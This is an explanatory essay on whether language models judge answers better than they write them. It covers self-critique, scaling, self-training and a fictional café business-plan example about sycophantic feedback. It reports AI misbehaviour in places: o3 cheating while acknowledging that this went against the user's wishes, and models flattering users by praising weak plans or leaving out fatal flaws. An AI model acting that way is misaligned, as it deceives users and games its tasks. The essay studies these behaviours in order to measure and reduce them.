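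*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of size and judgement. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took five models of increasing ability and trained each to summarise a particular aspect of a text, to say whether a summary had flaws, and to describe a flaw. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Each model learned all the tasks together, so it could use the same knowledge for each.

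Saunders and colleagues compared a model's abilities to write, judge and critique by using them to improve summaries. For writing, they scored a single summary. For judging, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it considered less likely to have a flaw. For critiquing, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticism. People then compared the chosen summary with an ordinary one from the same model.

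Even a perfect judge would score only 75% on this measure. Given two summaries, half the time it would keep the first, which gives a tie, and half the time it would replace the first with a better one. Its win rate would therefore be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 75%. A coin toss would score 50%, so any gap can be at most 25 points.

Choosing by verdict and choosing by critique both beat taking a single summary. This advantage may have grown slightly with model ability, but the trend was weak. Verdicts also beat critiques by about the same amount at every size, so larger models still seemed to detect flaws that they didn't describe. Some of the verdicts' advantage may come from irrelevant clues. For instance, a judge might have learned from its training examples that summaries in a particular human writer's style often had flaws.

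The researchers also tested tasks with known answers, including adding six-digit numbers, satisfying logical formulas, alphabetizing words and answering questions about a passage. Again the models judged better than they generated, except where they couldn't do the task at all. On addition and the reading questions, critiques worked better than verdicts. This may be because a program checked each critique, so a model could identify a digit as wrong without being sure and still get credit if it was right.

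Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. On balance, the larger models were better at criticising their own work. When the models revised their summaries and kept a revision only if they scored it higher, the larger models' summaries improved, while the smaller models' summaries improved little or not at all. So part of the larger models' advantage as judges came from having a finished text to inspect, which a model can also have as a writer when it revises a draft.

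Human readers' judgments were the standard for assessing the summaries, but the readers missed many flaws. They found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries on their own and in 78% with the help of the model's critiques. Some of those flaws were minor, but the critiques also helped readers find serious ones. If larger models make subtler mistakes, unaided readers will overrate their writing, and the gap between evaluation and generation will look smaller than it is.

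The study is a limited guide to current chatbots. The five models differed in their pretraining data as well as their size, and they learned to judge from thousands of human examples. None had gone through reinforcement learning, and the researchers said the improvement in critiques might not continue if it were added.

### A larger share of fewer mistakes

Song and colleagues avoided most effects of post-training by using base models. They tested 21 models, from half a billion to 72 billion weights, on GSM8K. The table gives their results for two model families when the models wrote out some reasoning, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and kept those that scored at least 8.

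| Model | Correct before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
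| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The absolute gap rises at first and then stays at about two points. The relative gap keeps rising with pretraining compute, apart from a dip at Qwen-1.5 7B. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add a similar amount to it.

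Both trends can hold because larger models make fewer mistakes. Qwen-2 1.5B got 51.2% of its answers wrong, and filtering removed 2.8 points of that, or about 5% of the errors. Qwen-2 72B got only 18.3% wrong, and filtering removed 2.1 points, or about 11%. The larger model caught twice the share of its errors, but it had little more than a third as many to catch, so its absolute gap was smaller. (The relative gaps in the table are higher than 5% and 11% because they are averages over questions.)

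For the same reason, the absolute gap on GSM8K has to approach zero as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the model still evaluates answers better than it generates them on harder problems. Tests of the largest models therefore need questions that those models still often get wrong.

The trend also depends on how the model judges. When the models scored answers by the probability they gave to the word "Correct" and kept roughly the top fifth, Qwen-2's relative gap rose from 4.6% in the smallest model to 19.7% at 7 billion weights, then fell to 13.0% at 72 billion. Qwen-1.5 14B chose so badly by this method that its relative gap was −15.5%. Judging through written reasoning gave steadier results, but not always the largest gains.

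The smallest models mostly had no useful gap. With written reasoning, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained less than one point each. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points by keeping the answers it rated most likely to be correct, but lost 6.6 points with a fixed cut-off instead.

When one of these models judges poorly, it may partly be because it fails to use information in its own internal activations. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models as they processed solutions to maths and science problems. The classifiers predicted the solutions' quality much better than the small models did when asked directly, usually after training on fewer than 100 examples of each score. But DeepSeek-V3 provided the scores treated as correct and Llama-3-8B wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that small models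 can judge their own work better than they produce it.

Song and colleagues separated the effect of a better writer from that of a better judge by having models judge one another's answers. A more capable judge widened the gap for a given writer, while a more capable writer narrowed it for a given judge because the writer's remaining errors were harder to detect. When a model judges its own answers, increasing its size changes both abilities at once, so the effect on the gap depends on which improves faster.

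*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a slightly different pattern with GPT-4o as the judge, whose verdicts helped weak-to-medium writers most. A very weak writer probably produces too few right answers to choose from, while a strong one makes fewer errors, and they are harder to spot.

These results fit the idea that judging an answer takes a simpler rule than producing one, once a model has the skills to apply it, but they don't rule out other causes. Noise could contribute, since the models sampled their answers at random, and Song and colleagues saw smaller gains when they lowered the temperature to 0.5. The fact that a verdict is easier to guess than an answer can't explain the gains, because random verdicts wouldn't raise the accuracy of the answers a model keeps.

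Sudoku is a clearer case of a gap that appears only once a model is capable enough, but even there, size isn't enough. The base versions of Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B each solved fewer than 2% of the small puzzles in Song and colleagues' test. Filtering lowered Llama-3's accuracy by 0.8 points and raised Llama-3.1's by 5.5. The two models are the same size, so differences in training must have mattered.

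Among post-trained models, the relative gap rose less regularly with size. It didn't rise steadily in the Qwen-1.5 or Qwen-2.5 chatbots, but it did in the Llama-2 chatbots, though there were only three of them. Post-training can also enlarge a gap. On Sudoku, filtering gained 17 points for the base version of Qwen-2 72B and 23 for the post-trained version, though they started with similar accuracy.

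### How self-training uses up the gap

When a model judges answers better than it writes them, developers can improve its answers by training it on the ones it approves. This improvement then shrinks the gap between its judging and its writing. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. It approves every right answer. Of the wrong answers, 20 contain mistakes it always catches, and 20 contain mistakes it always misses.

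| Share of answers | Before training | After training on approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong, and the model rejects them | 20% | 0% |
| Wrong, and the model approves them | 20% | 25% |
| Right after filtering | 75% | 75% |
| Gap | 15 points | 0 points |

After one round, the model no longer makes the mistakes it can catch, so filtering has nothing left to remove. Its judgement hasn't got worse. It would still reject the old mistakes if shown them, and a test on a mixture of answers from other models might still find a gap.

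Real verdicts are less consistent than this, so the process can take longer. Song and colleagues repeated it with Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion weights. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. On a harder set of maths problems, it took about four rounds. One round was enough when the 7-billion-weight model judged by the probability of "Correct".

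The training also made the models' answers less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of several attempts was right. Self-training raised this rate when the models had a few attempts but lowered it when they had many, probably because the models had rejected some rare but correct answers and learned to stop producing them. This didn't happen when the researchers filtered the answers against the true ones, but it did when a 72-billion-weight model judged the 7-billion-weight model's work, because the larger model still approved some wrong answers.

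*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits in newer, post-trained models. It used puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver has to work out which are which. The model judged each of its own solutions several times. The researchers kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed, then trained the model to prefer those it had approved to those it had rejected. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights.

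| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round using its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Revising solutions in response to its own feedback | 42.2% |
| Three rounds using its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Training on easier puzzles first | 44.8% |
| Training with the true answers | 53.3% |

The first round added 9.7 points. The best second round added 2.6 and the best third round only 0.8, which is small enough to be due to chance. Using the model's own verdicts could add little more, but the model could still have improved a lot. When Qi and colleagues used the true answers for the second round instead, accuracy rose from 40.7% to 53.2%.

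How much those verdicts helped depended heavily on the model's size. One round raised a 1-billion-weight model's accuracy only from 7.8% to 8.4%. A 12-billion-weight model reached 52.8% by revising its solutions using its own feedback, compared with 53.6% with the true answers. The true answers took the 4-billion-weight model almost as high, so something other than the quality of the verdicts may have limited the larger model, and the small gap may make its judgement look better than it was.

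These experiments measured the benefit of self-training, not the cause of the gap. They also don't show whether a developer could renew the gap by improving the judge. After one round of self-training, Gemma 3 4B was better at both solving puzzles and verifying solutions, so a model's ability to solve problems doesn't always simply overtake its ability to verify solutions.

Self-training makes it harder to compare finished chatbots of different sizes. Song and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's post-training already included a form of self-improvement. A large model might have a small gap because its developer has already narrowed it through self-training, while a smaller model from another company still has a gap because it hasn't been trained this way.

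### Current models on real work

The most capable current models are hard to place on any of these curves, because their developers publish little about their size or training. Tests can still show whether these models leave mistakes in their work that their own evaluations could catch. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six recent models at the research group Epoch AI. Staff gave the models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. The tasks in an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included graphic design and planning research projects.

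None of the six models met the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In the earlier round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. So a good judge would still find plenty to correct in even the strongest models' work. But these scores measure only generation. To look for a gap between evaluation and generation, a researcher would also have to ask the models to pick the best of several finished pieces of work, and compare their choices with the staff's grades.

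A model's bias towards its own work could distort such a test. When Song and colleagues had base models score their own maths answers, the most common score was ten out of ten. A model that overrates its own style can still pick the best of ten drafts, because all ten share that style. The bias matters when the model compares its work with someone else's or decides whether its own draft is good enough to submit.

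In Underwood and colleagues' tests of historical writing, reasoning models usually preferred a real answer from the period to their own weak one, but the old-fashioned prose may have made the real answers easy to recognise. A competent report by an Epoch employee has no such obvious sign of quality, and a model might treat the familiar style of its own report as a sign of quality instead. If a model did prefer its own report to a better one by a person, a researcher could have a third writer rewrite both in the same style and then repeat the comparison. If the preference disappeared, style would be the likely cause; otherwise, the model would seem to have misjudged the content.

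### Larger models and judgements of value

The studies of model size by Saunders, Song and Qi scored summaries, maths, facts and puzzles, so they give only indirect evidence about honesty and harm. The explanations imply different results for the café reply. A larger model should be more likely to compare the 900 coffees with the 400 villagers, which would remove one reason for a misleading reply. But if it still praises the plan because post-training rewarded praise, its greater ability may only make the praise more convincing.

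Some evidence suggests that capability alone doesn't remove this kind of gap. OpenAI's o3 could say that its cheating went against the user's wishes, and cheated anyway. But one model isn't enough to measure the effect of size, and Reblitz-Richardson's comparisons of acting and judging covered only small models, most of them about the same size.

A better test would compare models of several sizes trained the same way. For example, Meta makes Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. A researcher could give the chatbot versions of both the same scenarios about acting and judging, with and without pressure, and the same amount of time to reason. If Meta trained the two alike, similar gaps between judging and acting would suggest that the training method matters more than size. A much smaller gap in the larger model would count against that view.

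Self-training could reduce the gap on questions of honesty without making a model fully honest. If the café model rejected replies that called the plan "inspired" but approved polite replies that never mentioned the size of the village, a few rounds of training would remove that sort of praise and make the omission more common. The model's replies would then match its own evaluations, but the owner would still sign the lease without a warning about the village's size.

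Readers might not notice either, just as Saunders and colleagues' readers missed many flaws in the summaries until a model pointed them out. So as replies become more polished, a disagreement between the model and its human readers becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. One way to settle such cases is to show readers the model's specific criticism, here that 400 villagers can't buy 900 coffees a day, and let them check it before marking the reply again.

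## A worked diagnosis with invented numbers

This example applies the tests to one value-laden task: giving honest feedback on a weak business plan. The scores for both models are fictional, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 plans with a fatal flaw, such as the café that must sell 900 coffees a day in a village of 400 people. For each one, someone with no stake in the plan writes an honest reply that names the flaw and a flattering reply that doesn't. Independent readers mark the model's own replies as honest or not. They should look for inflated claims about the plan as well as compliments to the owner, because *Sycophantic Praise* found that models mostly overpraise people's work and conclusions rather than the people themselves. The score is the share of plans for which the model gives or picks the honest reply.

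Each test in the table keeps the changes made in the tests above it.

| Test | Score | Step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a reply, with random sampling | 60% | |
| It writes a reply with greedy decoding | 64% | 4 |
| It chooses which of the two supplied replies to send | 74% | 10 |
| The prompt also asks it to be honest | 81% | 7 |
| It also reasons in writing before choosing | 86% | 5 |
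| It judges, as an outsider, which reply an adviser should send | 90% | 4 |

The five steps add up to the 30-point gap. Sampling noise accounts for 4 points here, but that figure depends on the temperature. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), changing the temperature alone moved the rate of violations in simulated dilemmas by up to 48 percentage points.

Luck could account for the entire 10-point step. If the model chose the honest reply on the 640 plans where it had written one and guessed at random on the other 360, it would score 82%. It scored only 74%, so it must sometimes choose flattery even when an honest reply is available. The later tests offer the same two replies, and random guessing would score 50% on each, so easier guessing can't explain the last three steps.

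Naming honesty adds 7 points, which suggests that the model could identify the honest reply but wasn't always choosing on that basis. Reasoning adds another 5, perhaps because it lets the model compare the coffees with the villagers.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment much like these two steps. Models chose what a speaker would say about something like a friend's cake. The prompt gave the speaker's true opinion in stars and offered eight phrases (four descriptions and their negations). Telling models to be informative or to be kind shifted their choices in the expected direction, and more sharply than it did for people. When the prompt gave no goal, a small amount of reasoning generally made models favour information over kindness. But when the prompt told them to make the other person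 feel good, reasoning strengthened a pattern that Murthy and colleagues associate with sycophancy. The reasoning step could therefore be negative if the prompt asked for kindness instead of honesty.

### What the last step can show

In the last test, the prompt describes an adviser who has received the plan and asks which of the two replies the adviser should send. The replies, the request for honesty and the time to reason stay the same. A model that always acted on its own judgement should score the same in both roles. It could still gain from every earlier step, because noise, harder questions, a missing criterion and hurried answers can lower anyone's score. So only the last 4 points might reflect post-training that changed the model's conduct but not its judgement. Post-training may also be why the model needs a reminder to be honest, but the 7-point step isn't evidence of that because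 it has another explanation.

The last step has other possible causes too. The plan now belongs to a stranger instead of the user, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were less sycophantic about opinions in the third person than in the first. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) had models answer surveys in place of human respondents and found that third-person wording changed their answers. The paper suggests that the models may have been less likely to treat the survey as a test of themselves, less inclined to agree with the user, or predicting what people would answer instead of playing a person. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations. Pretraining might also contribute, since people in books and on forums are often more tactful to someone's face than behind their back.

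To check the post-training explanation, the researcher would repeat the last two tests on a chatbot made from the same base model with a different recipe, as in the comparison of Meta's and Ai2's versions of Llama. If the 4-point step disappeared, it would depend on the recipe. If it remained, the cause could be the base model or something the two recipes share.

Even with 1,000 plans, the estimate of this step's effect would be rough. Suppose taking the outsider's role corrects the model's choice on 100 plans and makes it wrong on 60. The net gain is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 6.5. With 100 plans and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −4 to 12.

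Murthy and colleagues trained two models with two sets of feedback and two training methods. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the balance between honesty and kindness more than the feedback or the method did. They attribute this partly to pretraining, but both starting models were already chatbots, so their developers' earlier post-training could be the cause instead.

### The same tests on a larger model

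Suppose the researcher repeats the tests on a larger model. The last two columns show the share of the remaining errors that each step removes. For example, the smaller model has a 36% error rate with greedy decoding, and choosing between two replies removes 10 of those 36 points, or 28%.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Step, smaller | Step, larger | Errors removed, smaller | Errors removed, larger |
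|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled reply | 60% | 75% | | | | |
| Greedy reply | 64% | 76% | 4 | 1 | 10% | 4% |
| Choice of two | 74% | 85% | 10 | 9 | 28% | 38% |
| Honesty named | 81% | 89% | 7 | 4 | 27% | 27% |
| Reasoning first | 86% | 92% | 5 | 3 | 26% | 27% |
| Outsider | 90% | 96% | 4 | 4 | 29% | 50% |

The absolute gap falls from 30 points to 21, but the relative gap, calculated here from the overall scores, rises from 75% (30/40) to 84% (21/25). Song and colleagues also found in their maths tests that only the relative gap kept rising.

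The steps for noise, naming honesty and reasoning were all smaller in points for the larger model. For naming honesty and reasoning, this was only because the larger model had fewer errors to fix, since each step removed about the same share of the remaining errors in both models. The noise step also removed a smaller share. The outsider step was 4 points in both models, but it removed half of the larger model's remaining errors, compared with 29% of the smaller model's.

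Absolute and proportional changes can support different conclusions about real models too. When Reblitz-Richardson had Meta's Llama reason about the stakes, norm-breaking fell by 14 more points under pressure than without it, but by about the same proportion in both cases.

From these fictional results, a researcher could reasonably expect noise to stay small in an even larger model on similar plans. The outsider step is harder to predict. It can't stay at 4 points forever, because it can't exceed the model's errors in choosing what to send, which total only 8 points in the larger model. If the developer also changed the post-training recipe between the two models, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of size. The researcher also couldn't use these scores to predict how either model would handle plans with subtler flaws, where noise and a lack of reasoning might matter more again.

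### The order of the steps

The steps add up to the whole gap in any order, but the size of each one depends on what the researcher has already changed. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, discuss the same problem in banking. When a bank's forecast of loan losses changes, analysts often swap in the new inputs one at a time and record how far the forecast moves. A different order can give each input a very different share of the total change. In an extreme case from *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), the first change gets all the credit and the second gets none.

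Suppose the researcher tests the smaller model with every combination of the last three changes, always offering the same two replies:

| Prompt | Choosing what to send | Judging as an outsider | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74% | 85% | 11 |
| Honesty named | 81% | 87% | 6 |
| Reasoning first | 82% | 88% | 6 |
| Both | 86% | 90% | 4 |

The outsider step accounts for 11 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes last, because by then reasoning and naming honesty have already fixed some of the same errors. Real effects can overlap in this way. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that adding one sentence that named the norm had about a third of the effect of reasoning about the stakes, with an uncertainty range of 18% to 64%. Reasoning may work partly by bringing up the norm.

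One solution is to average each step over every order, which gives its Shapley value. Three changes have six possible orders. The outsider step accounts for 11 points in two of them, 6 in two and 4 in two, so its average is 7. Naming honesty averages 4 points and reasoning 5. In the original order, naming honesty was the largest step and the outsider step the smallest, so averaging reverses their ranks.

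Averaging takes more tests because each change doubles the number of combinations. Three changes need eight, and all five need 32. Some of the 32 would make little sense, since an outsider who has to write the reply is doing the adviser's job. Mei and Lin recommend grouping changes that can't sensibly occur separately.

An average can also hide a useful distinction, as *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) points out about a similar method for comparing groups of people. The 11-point figure applies when, for example, a café owner types a plain question to a chatbot that answers at once. The 4-point figure applies when the prompt asks for honesty and the model reasons first. Both figures are worth publishing along with the average.

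### Unfair pairs and recited verdicts

The model may pick the honest reply for a reason other than honesty. Explaining a flaw takes space, so the honest replies may be longer or contain more lists. In a test of 30 pairs, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five language models almost always preferred text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, a preference that human readers didn't share. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models also favour replies shown in a certain position, their own writing and text they find familiar.

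A bias of this kind cancels out of the last step only if it is equally strong when the model acts and when it judges. To limit the problem, the researcher can give both replies the same formatting, vary their order and make the honest reply the longer one in exactly half the pairs. Comparing the two halves would reveal any remaining effect of length. If the outsider scored 98% when the honest reply was longer and 82% when it was shorter, the average would still be 90%, but length would be influencing the verdicts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also limited differences in length, keeping the rejected reply no more than twice as long as the preferred one when it studied other biases.

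A model that always picked the harsher reply would score 100%, because every plan in the test is weak. So the researcher should add sound plans, for which the honest reply is the encouraging one. If the outsider picked the harsher reply for 30% of the sound plans, its 90% score on the weak ones would be much less impressive.

The outsider may also be repeating a familiar opinion, such as "flattery is wrong", without examining the plan. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models nearly always explained their moral choices in the language of mature moral reasoning, though some chose actions that didn't match their explanations.

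Models are more likely to recite answers when test questions are familiar. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) first tested six models on moral scenarios from published research, and the models did at least as well as people without expert training. Kilov and colleagues note that the models may have seen those scenarios in training. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered.

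In the café example, the researcher can bury the village's population in a long description of the menu and furniture, then change it from 400 to 4,000 and then 40,000. Support for the warning should fall as the village grows. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes a similar check, in which verdicts should move steadily in one direction as harm or deception increases and everything else stays the same. An outsider that condemned the enthusiastic reply just as firmly at 40,000 would probably be reciting a criticism without taking the population into account.

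The opposite problem is a model that hasn't understood the plan. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophancy only if the model answers a neutral question correctly. The researcher could similarly ask the model how many coffees a day each villager would have to buy (2.25), and separately analyse the plans on which it can't answer such questions.

### Why training text needs a training run

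None of the five steps measures the effect of the training text. Every score comes from weights that already contain whatever the model learned from reviews, corrections and sales copy, and no prompt can undo that learning. Two models could get the same six scores even if one learned to spot bad plans from reviews in its pretraining text and the other from examples of criticism in post-training.

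Counting the reviews wouldn't settle it either. Davidson and colleagues consider such estimates nearly impossible even when the training data is released, and a count wouldn't show what the model learned from the reviews.

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how much some data contributed to a model from how sensitive the finished model is to that data. Measuring the contribution requires retraining the model without the data. A researcher who has only the finished model can train it a little further, with and without the data, but this measures only sensitivity. For example, a model might have learned to judge business plans entirely from reviews, yet barely change with further training on them because it has nothing left to learn from them.

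The researcher would therefore have to run the pretraining experiment proposed earlier, with and without criticism, then give both copies the same post-training. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a similar experiment that applies one recipe to base models differing only in their pretraining, to test whether pretraining sets the gap between judging and acting. Suppose the copy trained on criticism scored 60% for sampled replies and 90% as an outsider, and the other copy scored 60% and 82%. The criticism would then account for 8 of the 30 points. If the second copy instead scored 52% and 82%, its gap would also be 30 points, and the criticism would have improved the model's writing as much as its judging.
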